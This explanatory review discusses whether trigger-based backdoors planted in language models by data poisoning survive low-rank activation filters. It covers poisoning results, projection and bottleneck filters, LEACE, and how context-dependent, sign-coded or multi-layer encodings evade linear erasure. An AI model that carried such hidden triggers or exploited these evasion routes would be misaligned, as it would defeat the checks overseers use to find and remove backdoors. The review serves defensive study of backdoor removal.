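# Can redundantly encoded hidden behaviors survive low-rank activation filters?

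## What is a low-rank activation filter, and how could a hidden behavior survive one?

A low-rank activation filter is a linear operation that a defender inserts into a language model to delete part of its internal state as it processes text. The defender wants to disable a backdoor, which is a behavior that someone trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. Some internal signal has to connect the phrase to the behavior, so deleting that signal should stop the phrase from triggering it. Deleting a narrow part of the state is enough if that part holds the whole signal. But the behavior may survive if the encoding is redundant, meaning that the rest of the network can still recover the signal after losing part of it.

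### Backdoors and triggers

Language models learn from text that developers collect largely from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the finished model acquires a behavior of the attacker's choosing. The result is a backdoor if the behavior appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker does not need much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size. For the largest model that was 0.00016% of the training text. (The planted behavior was gibberish after the trigger. With 100 documents it did not take.)

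*Gaperon* (Godey et al., 2025) describes a harmless example of a hidden behavior. The researchers deliberately planted two triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words, in a family of English-French models. One trigger makes the models continue English text in French, and the other makes them continue it in German. For each trigger, the researchers wrote 25,600 poisoned samples consisting of an English passage, the trigger, and a continuation in the new language. They scattered these through a training corpus of trillions of tokens, so that each sample appeared once. When tested with the French trigger on 1,000 new documents, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time.

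That percentage is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the hidden behavior appears. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) give examples from their own similar backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. In one, the words "Duende Lagom Boketto" interrupt an English sentence about brewers, and the text continues in German about hot drinks such as coffee.

A model that produces nonsense on every prompt has an ASR of zero, so ASR alone is not a fair test. For their language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues therefore also measure how often the model stays in English when there is no trigger and how often it does so after a phrase that resembles the trigger. Attackers want both rates to be high so that nobody notices the backdoor, and defenders want the first to stay high after the repair.

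### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of d numbers for each token position. The list begins as a code for the token itself. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the list:

state after layer ℓ = initial code + sum of all updates up to layer ℓ

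This running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of component update it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. The three Latin words can change the next token only if their effect reaches that list.

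A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space. If each token position carried just three numbers, they would fix a point in a room. A direction is an arrow of length one from the center of the room. All the multiples of one arrow form a line, and all the combinations of two arrows that don't lie on the same line form a flat sheet. Lines and sheets through the center are subspaces. The rank of a subspace is the number of independent arrows needed to build it, which is one for a line, two for a sheet, and three for the whole room. Adding a third arrow that lies in the sheet does not raise the rank.

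Suppose a certain prompt puts the state at (4, 1, 1), and the same prompt with the trigger puts it at (7, 4, 4). The trigger has added (3, 3, 3), which changes all three numbers but lies along one direction, u = (1, 1, 1)/√3. This is common in the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no operation there singles out the individual coordinates, often loosely called neurons, so a meaningful direction can involve all of them.

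Filters rest on the assumption that such directions exist and that a few of them matter for a given behavior. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) supports this assumption. It found that models write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. But Barez and colleagues treat the general idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation, not a law. They list counterexamples in which features interact nonlinearly or extend over several interacting subspaces. Models may also use more directions than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

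To find out what a state contains, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. The usual kind compares a weighted sum of the d numbers with a threshold. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, but it is causal only if changing the signal changes the model's behavior.

A probe can also miss a signal that drives a model's output. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell natural French from English at every layer of the Gaperon model. Through a stretch of the later layers, the probes classified triggered text as English, but corrupting the state at the final position in those same layers stopped the switch to French. A linear probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger might detect the signal, because it would be trained on a different distinction.

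### Two filters, two ranks

A projection filter deletes a chosen subspace and leaves the rest of the state exactly as it was. Its formula is

x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x

Here x is the state, I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and U is a matrix with d rows and k columns. Each column of U is a direction to delete, with length one and at right angles to the others. Uᵀx measures how far x extends along each of these directions. Multiplying the result by U gives the part of x that lies along them, which the filter subtracts from x. The number k is the removed rank.

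In the three-dimensional example, k is 1, and the filter subtracts the average of the three numbers from each of them. The ordinary state (4, 1, 1) and the triggered state (7, 4, 4) both become (2, −1, −1), so no later computation on that state can depend on the trigger. The drawback is that the filter also changes the ordinary state, because that state has a component along u.

Even when k is small, a filter can damage abilities other than the one it targets. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, deleted two of the 4,096 dimensions at every layer of the model Pythia-6.9B. This destroyed 89.5% of its in-context copying, the ability to repeat a sequence from earlier in the prompt, while deleting a random pair of dimensions destroyed 0.2%. The targeted deletion also raised the average prediction loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which means that the probability the model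 gave to the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, by a factor of about 5,400. In GPT-2-large, the same procedure removed 81.8% of copying and raised the loss by 1.3 nats, which is a factor of under four.

The projection can be built into the weights instead of running as a separate step. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) do this in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* by editing the matrices through which layers add to the residual stream, so that the edited layers no longer add anything along the backdoor direction.

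A bottleneck filter works by limiting what gets through. Hernandez (2024), in *If You Don’t Understand It, Don’t Use It*, placed an extra linear layer inside GPT-2, in series, so that every activation at that point had to pass through it. Such a layer can be written as

x′ = BAx

where A compresses the d numbers to r numbers and B expands them to d again. The number r is the retained rank, and the layer loses at least d − r dimensions on the way. Hernandez froze the model and trained only the filter, with ordinary next-word prediction on clean text, at retained ranks from 100 to 700 out of GPT-2's 768.

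"Low-rank" therefore means nearly opposite things for projection filters and bottlenecks. In GPT-2, a rank-1 projection filter removes one of 768 dimensions, the smallest cut possible, while a rank-1 bottleneck would keep only one and wreck the model. Even Hernandez's widest bottleneck, at r = 700, discards 68 dimensions, and the narrowest, at r = 100, discards 668. A claim that a backdoor "survives a low-rank filter" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the rank counts the dimensions removed or kept.

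In a projection, the defender chooses which directions to delete, whereas a bottleneck learns this during training and can also rotate and rescale what it lets through. Hernandez's training text contained no triggers, so training did not specifically penalize the trigger signal. One would expect the bottleneck to remove the signal only to the extent that it lies in dimensions that aren't needed for clean text.

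### What the defender knows

An informed defender, who knows the trigger, can run the same prompts with and without it, average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives the difference-in-means direction, which was u in the three-dimensional example. Kim and colleagues work in this setting. They assume that the defender also knows how the trigger enters a prompt and has full access to the weights, but has neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model. Before scaling, Kim and colleagues also subtract the part of the difference that points along the average ordinary activation, so that removing the direction does less harm to normal text.

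An uninformed defender has no triggered prompts to compare and must use a more general criterion, such as what is needed to process clean text, which Hernandez's filter uses. Anyone who downloads a model from a stranger is more likely to be in this position. Yet most existing defenses require the trigger, as Bouger and colleagues point out, which puts the defender at a disadvantage.

There are also positions in between. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, test four of them:

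- the defender knows the full set of triggers;
- the defender knows one trigger from the set;
- the defender has only guesses at what a trigger might look like;
- the defender has no trigger at all and compares prompts with and without a harmless polite ending such as "thank you".

Their filter applies the same I − UUᵀ operation to the weights of small add-on modules instead of to activations. The scale is still useful for activation filters, because a result obtained with the full set of triggers may be of very little use in predicting how well a filter works for a defender who has none.

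### Five meanings of "spread out"

Researchers who cannot remove a backdoor cleanly often suspect that the model stores it in a distributed way. Hernandez did, after many filters in the GPT-2 experiment removed only part of the planted text, and left open whether that meant replication or something else. At least five arrangements could fit the description:

- **One direction spread over many neurons.** The trigger changes a large number of coordinates, always in the same proportions.
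- **Several directions that always carry the same copy.** Whenever the trigger is present, the signal appears along all of them at once, and later layers could use any of them.
- **Different directions in different contexts.** The signal takes one direction in a recipe, say, and another in a legal contract.
- **Copies at different layers or positions.** The signal is present at several depths of the network or at several tokens of the prompt.
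- **Codes that no linear reader can see.** The trigger changes how the numbers relate to one another in a way that no weighted sum of them reveals.

Whether a hidden behavior can survive a filter depends on which of these meanings applies. Spreading one direction over many neurons does not protect the behavior from a projection filter aimed at that direction. In the example, the change of (3, 3, 3) affected every coordinate, and a rank-1 filter removed all of it.

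A hidden behavior could also survive if its trigger changes activations differently in different contexts. Suppose the trigger adds (3, 3, 3) in recipes but (0, 3, −3) in contracts. A defender who had measured only recipes would build a filter that removes u, and the change in contracts would pass through untouched because it is at right angles to u. Copies elsewhere in the network can also survive, because a filter at one layer doesn't remove what later layers add from other positions.

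A trigger can also be encoded in a way that a linear reader cannot decode. For example, two numbers could have the same sign when the trigger is present, (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and opposite signs when it is absent, (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average to zero, so the difference in means is also zero and gives the defender no direction to delete.

A successful filter also doesn't show which arrangement a model uses. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing, but other, unidentified structures may also affect refusal. Similarly, finding a direction that switches off a backdoor on the tested prompts doesn't rule out other structures that affect the backdoor.

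The case of several simultaneous copies is the hardest to judge by intuition. The copies strengthen and weaken together, and the filter acts on their sum, so one filter might remove them all even though each copy looks like a backup that would survive the loss of the others. Whether it can must be worked out algebraically.

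## When does removing a few directions remove the signal, and when does a copy survive?

One filter can remove any number of copies of a trigger signal if the copies always keep the same proportions to one another. If the proportions change from prompt to prompt, part of the signal survives. Examples with two to four dimensions can show both outcomes. In each, the trigger changes the residual stream, a projection filter deletes a direction, and a reader (a probe or a later part of the network) uses what remains. When the trigger adds a shift, the surviving share of the signal is the shift's squared length after filtering divided by its squared length before.

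### Copies that strengthen and weaken together

Suppose the trigger writes a flag of strength a on three axes of a four-dimensional state. The shift is

a(1, 1, 1, 0)

and its squared length is 3a². A defender who deletes only the first axis leaves a(0, 1, 1, 0), with a squared length of 2a², so two thirds of the signal survives. Whether the hidden behavior survives too depends on the reader. One that adds up the three axes and responds above 1.5a used to receive 3a and now receives 2a, which is still enough. One that uses only the first axis receives nothing, and the two spare copies are no help to it.

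A difference-in-means filter removes all three copies by deleting the direction u = (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3. The shift has length √3·a along u, so subtracting it removes exactly a from each of the three axes. The defender doesn't need to know that there are three copies. The same method would remove three hundred copies, or copies of unequal strength such as a(5, 1, 2, 0), because copies in fixed proportions always add up to a shift along a single direction.

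The proportions can also vary between prompts. If the trigger adds a(2, 1, 0, 0) to half of the prompts and a(0, 1, 2, 0) to the other half, the average shift is still a(1, 1, 1, 0), so the defender builds the same filter. This time the filter leaves a(1, 0, −1, 0) in the first half and a(−1, 0, 1, 0) in the second, which is 40% of the signal's squared length.

Let S be the matrix whose columns are all the shifts that the trigger causes, on any prompt. A projection filter deletes all of these shifts when (I − UUᵀ)S = 0, so the removed rank k must be at least the rank of S. A bottleneck filter deletes them when BAS = 0. Extra copies protect a signal from a well-aimed filter only if they raise the rank of S.

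A filter can also miss part of the signal because defenders estimate directions from a limited number of prompts. If the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one, the filter leaves 1 − c² of the signal. At a cosine of 0.95, an error of about 18 degrees, roughly 10% remains.

### What equal averages guarantee

A defender can rarely list every shift, but can compute the average state in each class, here "trigger" and "no trigger". *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear classifier can predict the class better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average state. A constant guess gives the same probabilities for every state, and "better" means a lower average loss under any convex loss function. Convex losses include the usual ones for training classifiers.

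A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average state. By Jensen's inequality, its average convex loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. So if all classes have the same average state, no linear classifier can do better than one that gives the same answer for every state. Conversely, if the averages differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to a constant classifier lowers its loss.

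The theorem also shows how many dimensions the edit must delete. A linear edit P equalizes the class averages exactly when PΣ = 0, where each column of Σ is proportional to the gap between one class's average and the overall average. These gaps sum to zero when weighted by class size, so at least one is redundant, and the edit needs to delete at most one fewer dimension than there are classes. For a trigger that is either present or absent, one dimension is enough. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, an older language model, they deleted 17 dimensions. An earlier method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes its direction, deleted 360 and still left some of the information readable.

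LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) satisfies this condition while changing the states as little as possible. Ordinary projection along the difference in means also satisfies it, but usually changes the states more. *MidSteer* (2026), which presents a framework for steering generative models, proves that deleting a single direction is the special case of LEACE for activations with zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. The adjusted direction that Kim and colleagues use does not quite meet the condition. They leave in the part of the difference that lies along the average ordinary activation, so a linear reader could still find that part.

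He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE guarantees a linear probe will score at chance on the data used to fit LEACE. A defender therefore can't learn how a filter performs on new prompts by training a linear probe on the prompts that produced it. Even when the overall averages are equal, the averages within each kind of text may differ.

### A different axis for each context

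Take three equally common contexts, say recipes, contracts and emails, and let the trigger write its flag on a different axis in each. The shifts are a(1, 0, 0), a(0, 1, 0) and a(0, 0, 1). Their average is (a/3)(1, 1, 1), so the difference-in-means filter again deletes (1, 1, 1)/√3. In recipes, this leaves

a(2/3, −1/3, −1/3)

which has a squared length of 2a²/3. Two thirds of the signal survives there, and the same share survives in contracts and emails. Yet the three remainders cancel when averaged, so the overall difference in means is now zero. By the theorem, no linear classifier applied to the whole mixture can do better than a constant guess.

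With m equally common contexts, the filter leaves 1 − 1/m of the signal in each, which is 90% for ten contexts. The reader for recipes previously received the value a on its axis and now receives (1 − 1/m)a. If it responds to values above a/2, three contexts are enough for the behavior to survive. An MLP could implement such readers with one unit per axis, since many of its units respond only above a threshold.

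The remedy is to measure the shift separately in each context and delete all of these shifts. The defender must then know which contexts matter and remove rank m, as required under the rule about S.

The same structure occurs in real medical images. He and colleagues studied embeddings of chest X-rays, which are lists of numbers that a vision model computes from each image. A hospital might share these embeddings so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attack on the pooled embeddings did worse at detecting the chest tube than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally count as success. But the chest tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes in four vision models, and information of this kind persisted in all four. Their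 alternative, TC-LEACE, uses a single projection to equalize the averages within each group.

They also proved that a filter sometimes cannot equalize the averages both within groups and overall. The reason is simple to see with two contexts. Suppose the filter has already made triggered and untriggered recipes average the same, and likewise for contracts. The overall difference in means is then

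β × (average recipe − average contract)

where β is the share of recipes among triggered prompts minus their share among untriggered ones. If the trigger turns up more often in recipes, β is not zero, and the only way left to equalize the overall averages is to erase the linear difference between recipes and contracts, which the model presumably needs. A defender who runs identical prompts with and without the trigger avoids the problem, because β is then zero. One who collects triggered prompts from real use may end up with a filter aimed partly at recipes.

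### Shifts that average to zero

A trigger can also move the state in opposite directions on different prompts. Suppose it shifts the state along a direction v, by +av half of the time and −av the other half. The average shift is zero, so a difference-in-means filter has nothing to delete. But the variance along v still increases. If ordinary states have a variance of 1 along v and a is 3, triggered states have a variance of 10.

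Such changes appear in the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each number in the state and how each pair of numbers varies together. Subtracting the untriggered matrix from the triggered one gives a²vvᵀ, a rank-one matrix whose only direction is v. A filter along v then removes the signal, so the defender needed a better statistic but not a higher-rank filter.

Deleting the most visible direction can leave a signal that deleting another direction would remove. In the sign code from the previous section, triggered states are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and untriggered states are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The variances of the two groups differ most along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Deleting (1, 1)/√2 sends both triggered states to (0, 0) and leaves the untriggered ones unchanged, so any reader sensitive to size can still tell them apart. Deleting the first axis removes the signal completely, because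 both groups then have +1 or −1 on the second axis, equally often.

With a similar code that uses three numbers, a defender who compares both means and covariances would find no difference. Each number is +1 or −1, and their product is +1 with the trigger and −1 without it, with every allowed combination equally likely. In both groups, each number averages zero and no two are correlated. Yet deleting any one of the three numbers destroys the signal, because the other two take all four combinations equally often in both groups. The code therefore has no redundancy, and a filter could break it by accident.

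In real networks, covariances account for a good part of the signal that averages miss. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts (sycophancy, the gender of a biography's subject, and the safety of a response) from 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to recover each one. After LEACE, this network scored 18.6 percentage points above always guessing the most common answer. When they also deleted the two leading directions of the covariance difference, the margin fell to 8.9 points.

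Erasing all covariance differences is harder to turn into a filter. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a version of LEACE that erases them by applying a different transformation to each class. To filter a backdoor this way, one would have to know in advance whether the trigger is present. The transformations can also add information about the class they are supposed to hide. The paper also describes a method that applies the same projection to every state, but it removes only some of the covariance information.

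### Readers that aren't linear

Language models are not linear, so later layers may still be able to use a signal that no linear classifier can read. One approach to removing it uses a kernel, a formula for comparing two states that lets linear methods work as if the states had extra coordinates, such as products of the original ones. With the product of the two numbers as an extra coordinate, a linear classifier can read the sign code, because the product is +1 for triggered states and −1 for untriggered ones.

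Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used several kernels to erase gender from word vectors. The erasure worked fairly well against classifiers with the same kernel and settings, which recovered gender 49% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the kernel. This protection did not carry over to other classifiers. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time, whichever kernel the researchers had used. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel recovered gender 59% of the time, but even one that differed only in its polynomial kernel's settings recovered it 98% of the time.

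*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linear erasure in a kernel's enlarged space can fail because it protects only against readers that are linear in that space. The paper's method, Obliviator, instead trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the state and the concept, which is zero only when the two are independent. It is designed to preserve useful information at every step.

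In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) present the method closest to a projection filter. They train an orthogonal projection so that the entire distributions of the classes match, not only their averages. The rank is adjustable, and deleting more dimensions removes more of the concept and more of everything else. They still describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem.

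Avitan and colleagues improved results considerably in 2026. They repeatedly trained a nonlinear probe and edited the states to make the target concept harder to predict, moving them only along directions in which natural states vary nearby. They allowed at most three points of lost accuracy on a second concept they wanted to keep, such as profession when erasing gender. Their best variant could stay within this limit in 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept, and in 32 of those it brought a fresh probe down to chance. Obliviator did so in 13 of 39. However, these edits differ from state to state, so they are not a fixed low-rank filter.

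*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a representation independent of a concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original state from that representation and the concept's label. On BERT's representations of biographies, the method kept about 74% accuracy at predicting profession when accuracy at predicting gender was near chance. The two versions of Obliviator kept 56% and 61% at the same level of erasure. The decoder could perhaps be used as a filter by always giving it the label for an absent trigger. Simai and colleagues did something similar with toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. At a moderate setting, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and its text became only slightly less fluent.

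Their method is guaranteed to work against all readers only if the reconstruction is perfect and the independence is exact, and training may achieve neither. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) offers an erasure function with a similar guarantee, but it assumes that the states take finitely many values and that the defender knows their distribution. Belrose and colleagues suspect that a general solution can't be achieved without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, a state could hold encrypted information that no practical method could decode.

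These experiments are too strict a test for a defender against backdoors because the probes train on the filtered states and can adapt to them, while the later layers of a finished model cannot. A probe can therefore succeed even when the backdoor no longer works. The experiments are too lenient in another respect, because the erasure methods had labeled examples of the concept, which a defender has only if they already know the trigger.

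### Copies elsewhere in the network

The residual stream is a running total of layer updates, so a filter at one layer and position doesn't remove what later layers add. If a later update contains the trigger signal, it restores the signal at full strength. Suppose a defender filters only the final position of a prompt and the trigger appears twenty tokens earlier. The earlier tokens' states still carry the signal, and an attention head in the next layer can copy it to the final position.

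Filtering every position at that layer closes this route. In a standard transformer, later layers receive the prompt only through the residual stream, so they cannot restore information that is missing from all positions. They can, however, change the form of information that remains. If the filter removes the difference in means but misses a sign code, a later MLP can convert the code into a shift in the mean. A linear probe could then find the trigger a few layers after the filter, even though the filter had passed every linear test.

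For this reason, when filters are applied at several layers, each one has to be fitted with the earlier ones in place. Belrose and colleagues warn that fitting a filter to each layer of the unmodified model and then switching them all on may fail, because each edit changes the input to later layers. Instead, they filter the first layer, run the filtered states through the next layer, fit a filter to the result, and continue to the last layer.

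They used this procedure, which they call concept scrubbing, to remove part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69, so the increase came mainly from which directions were removed rather than how many. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss reached 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with word frequencies alone.

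The choice of layer matters too. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the model's predictions changed only mildly up to layer 8 and degraded most at layer 11. But linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers. A defender who filters the layer where a probe works best may therefore miss the layer where the signal most affects the model's predictions.

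### The cost of keeping an overlapping direction

Models use part-of-speech information, so removing it was bound to hurt them. Removing a trigger's direction may also hurt a model, even though ordinary text probably doesn't use the trigger signal, because that direction may overlap with one the model needs, such as a direction involved in refusing harmful requests. Let v be the trigger's direction and u the direction to keep, both unit vectors, with cosine similarity ρ. An orthogonal filter that removes v leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of u.

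An oblique projection can avoid this loss. Orthogonal and oblique filters both move each state along v and differ only in how far. The orthogonal filter subtracts the state's entire component along v, including whatever u contributes. The oblique filter uses a different measurement to determine how much to subtract, and that measurement can be chosen to give zero for u.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the benefit of LEACE with a state of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 at random. The second is the first plus z, where z is +1 or −1 and marks the class. An orthogonal filter and LEACE both erase z completely. The orthogonal filter sets the second number to zero, which changes the state by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE sets the second number equal to the first, which subtracts only z and changes the state by a squared distance of 1.

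But oblique projections must amplify some inputs. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that a linear edit that deletes v and leaves u unchanged must stretch some state by a factor of at least

(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2)

For example, the state u − ρv is the part of u at right angles to v, and its length is √(1 − ρ²). The edit deletes the −ρv term and leaves u, which has length 1.

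For ρ = 0.73, ρ² is 0.533 and 1 − ρ² is 0.467, so the factor is 1/√0.467, or about 1.46. The defender can accept that the filter enlarges some inputs by 46%, or use an orthogonal filter and lose 53% of the squared length of u. There is also a compromise. An edit that never amplifies anything can keep u pointing the same way, but has to shrink it to 68% of its length or less. The cost is small for moderate overlaps and climbs steeply as the directions converge:

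| Cosine ρ | Share of u's squared length left by an orthogonal filter | Minimum amplification if u stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.73 | 47% | 1.46 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 |

When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed some models with LEACE, it amplified the activations at certain layers until the computation failed. This never happened with orthogonal projections. They fixed the problem by blending the LEACE projection with an orthogonal one just enough to stop the growth. The blend still erases the concept, because any weighted average of two edits that satisfy PΣ = 0 also satisfies it.

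Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, show that if someone retrains a linear classifier on the filtered states without regularization (a penalty on large weights), all projections that delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions, because retraining compensates for the differences between them. A language model's later layers are not retrained, so the choice of projection does affect their output. Holstege and colleagues designed an oblique projection that removes a concept and exactly preserves the states' covariance with a chosen task. The defender has to choose that task in advance, and the filter may still damage information needed for other tasks.

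At a cosine of 1 or −1, no linear edit can separate the two directions. Samanta and colleagues created this case in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers, with features A and B at opposite ends of the same axis. LEACE reduced the detection of B to chance but more than doubled the average error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044. Training the network to output nothing for B left the error on A unchanged, because the output stage is nonlinear and can handle the two ends of an axis differently. But the signal for B was still inside the network. Restoring only the output stage's bias for B brought the detection score back to 0.82, compared with 0.85 originally and 0.5 for chance.

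## Can anyone count the directions a behavior uses?

The rank of S, the matrix of all the shifts that a trigger causes, is the minimum number of directions that a projection filter must delete to remove them. A defender would like to know that number before choosing k. The usual way to estimate it is to train a probe, delete the direction it uses, train another probe on what remains, and count how many times this works. The counts often run to dozens or hundreds, but a high count is not strong evidence of redundancy, because a single well-chosen deletion can sometimes remove the same signal.

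### Fit, delete, refit

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A probe's nullspace is the set of states for which its weighted sum is zero. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the states onto the probe's nullspace, which deletes the direction the probe used.
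3. Train a new probe on the projected states.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

For a yes-or-no property, each round deletes one direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a property with more classes, the probe has a set of weights for each class, so a round can delete up to one direction per class.

Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. For BERT's representations of short biographies, they ran 300 rounds. They concluded that gender information is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Deleting the first ten INLP directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left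 it at 80.7%. They inferred that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would find hard to imagine.

Such counts suggest redundancy because if a second probe succeeds after the first one's direction is removed, some of the signal must have survived. If this happens 35 times, the model seems to have at least 35 directions from which gender can be read, and a filter that deletes three of them seems bound to fail.

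*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reported even larger counts for grammatical properties in BERT. The researchers deleted 738 directions for the grammatical relations between words, 585 for fine-grained parts of speech and 264 for coarse ones. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, the count for grammatical relations reached 820, which is just the number of rounds (20) multiplied by the number of classes (41). BERT's states have only 768 dimensions, so at least 52 of those 820 deletions cannot have removed anything new.

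The counts also vary between runs. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with the same three properties and got 779, 765 and 240. They attribute the variation to random factors in INLP. When they used class averages to choose the directions, they needed to delete only 41, 45 and 12, one per class, to bring probe accuracy close to or below that of always guessing the most common class.

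*LEACE* outperformed INLP on parts of speech. INLP deleted 360 directions over 20 rounds and still did not remove all the part-of-speech information. Those deletions damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6 instead of layer 11, so the deletion method can change which layer seems to matter.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection along a difference in averages hid gender in word vectors from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Most of INLP's effects appeared only after linear probes had already failed, so the later rounds probably changed the vectors in ways that had little to do with gender.

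A count can also be too low. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time. INLP can miss signals that survive only within groups, so in some experiments Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's probe on one randomly chosen profession.

### How one signal can take two rounds

INLP can overcount directions because the best direction for reading a signal often differs from the direction along which the signal shifts the state. Training may tilt a probe's direction to cancel noise, and deleting the tilted direction leaves part of the signal in the state.

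Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove this with a state of two numbers:

X = (S + aN, N)

S and N are independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, and N is noise. The constant a controls how much of the noise is mixed into the first number. Changing a loses no information, because subtracting a times the second number from the first recovers S.

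If a is 0, the state is (S, N). A probe uses the first axis, and deleting that axis leaves only N, so the count of directions is one.

If a is 1, the state is (S + N, N). The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first to get S exactly, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. Deleting this direction leaves only the component along (1, 1)/√2, which is

(S + 2N)/√2

This still contains S, because a refitted probe can predict the label correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A second round deletes the refitted probe's direction too, which removes the rest of the state, so the count is two.

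But deleting the first axis alone would have been enough, because it turns (S + N, N) into (0, N), which contains no information about S. A difference-in-means filter would delete exactly that axis, because the averages for positive and negative labels differ only along it.

Jin and colleagues prove that the count is two for every nonzero a when the probe uses least squares, with or without a standard penalty on large weights. The proof assumes unlimited data and rounds that continue until the probe detects no signal at all. If a is tiny, the signal left after the first round is also tiny, and a practical stopping rule might end the process there.

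They distinguish five quantities that people may have in mind when they ask how many dimensions a concept has:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value if a = 0 | Value if a ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of underlying variables that determine the label | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest linear measurements that keep everything the state reveals about the label | 1 | 1 |
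| Cross-covariance rank | Number of independent directions along which the average state changes with the label | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Number of rounds before the stopping rule applies | 1 | 2 |
| Linear guarding rank | Fewest directions a linear edit must delete to hide the label to a stated standard | 1 | 1 |

A defender choosing k needs to know the linear guarding rank, but INLP gives the erasure count. If INLP hides the label, the guarding rank is at most the rank of everything INLP deleted, and it may be far lower.

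INLP's overcount is a problem for a defender even if we consider only the fixed coordinates of a finished model. With a = 1, INLP counts two directions when the correct count is one.

The gap can be much larger in finite experiments. Jin and colleagues were responding partly to an analysis of video models by Joseph and colleagues, who had taken tens of successive probes as a sign that the models spread physical variables over many directions. To imitate that procedure, Jin and colleagues placed an angle, stored as its sine and cosine, in a four-dimensional state with two noise variables. Deleting two directions is enough to hide the angle. With 4,000 samples and no mixing, the procedure stopped after one round of two deletions in all 20 runs. With a = 1, it lasted 5.75 rounds on average, with a cap of eight. Counting two directions per round would give more than 11 directions in a four-dimensional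 space. Small samples also caused errors. Even without mixing, 45% of runs with 500 samples went past the first round.

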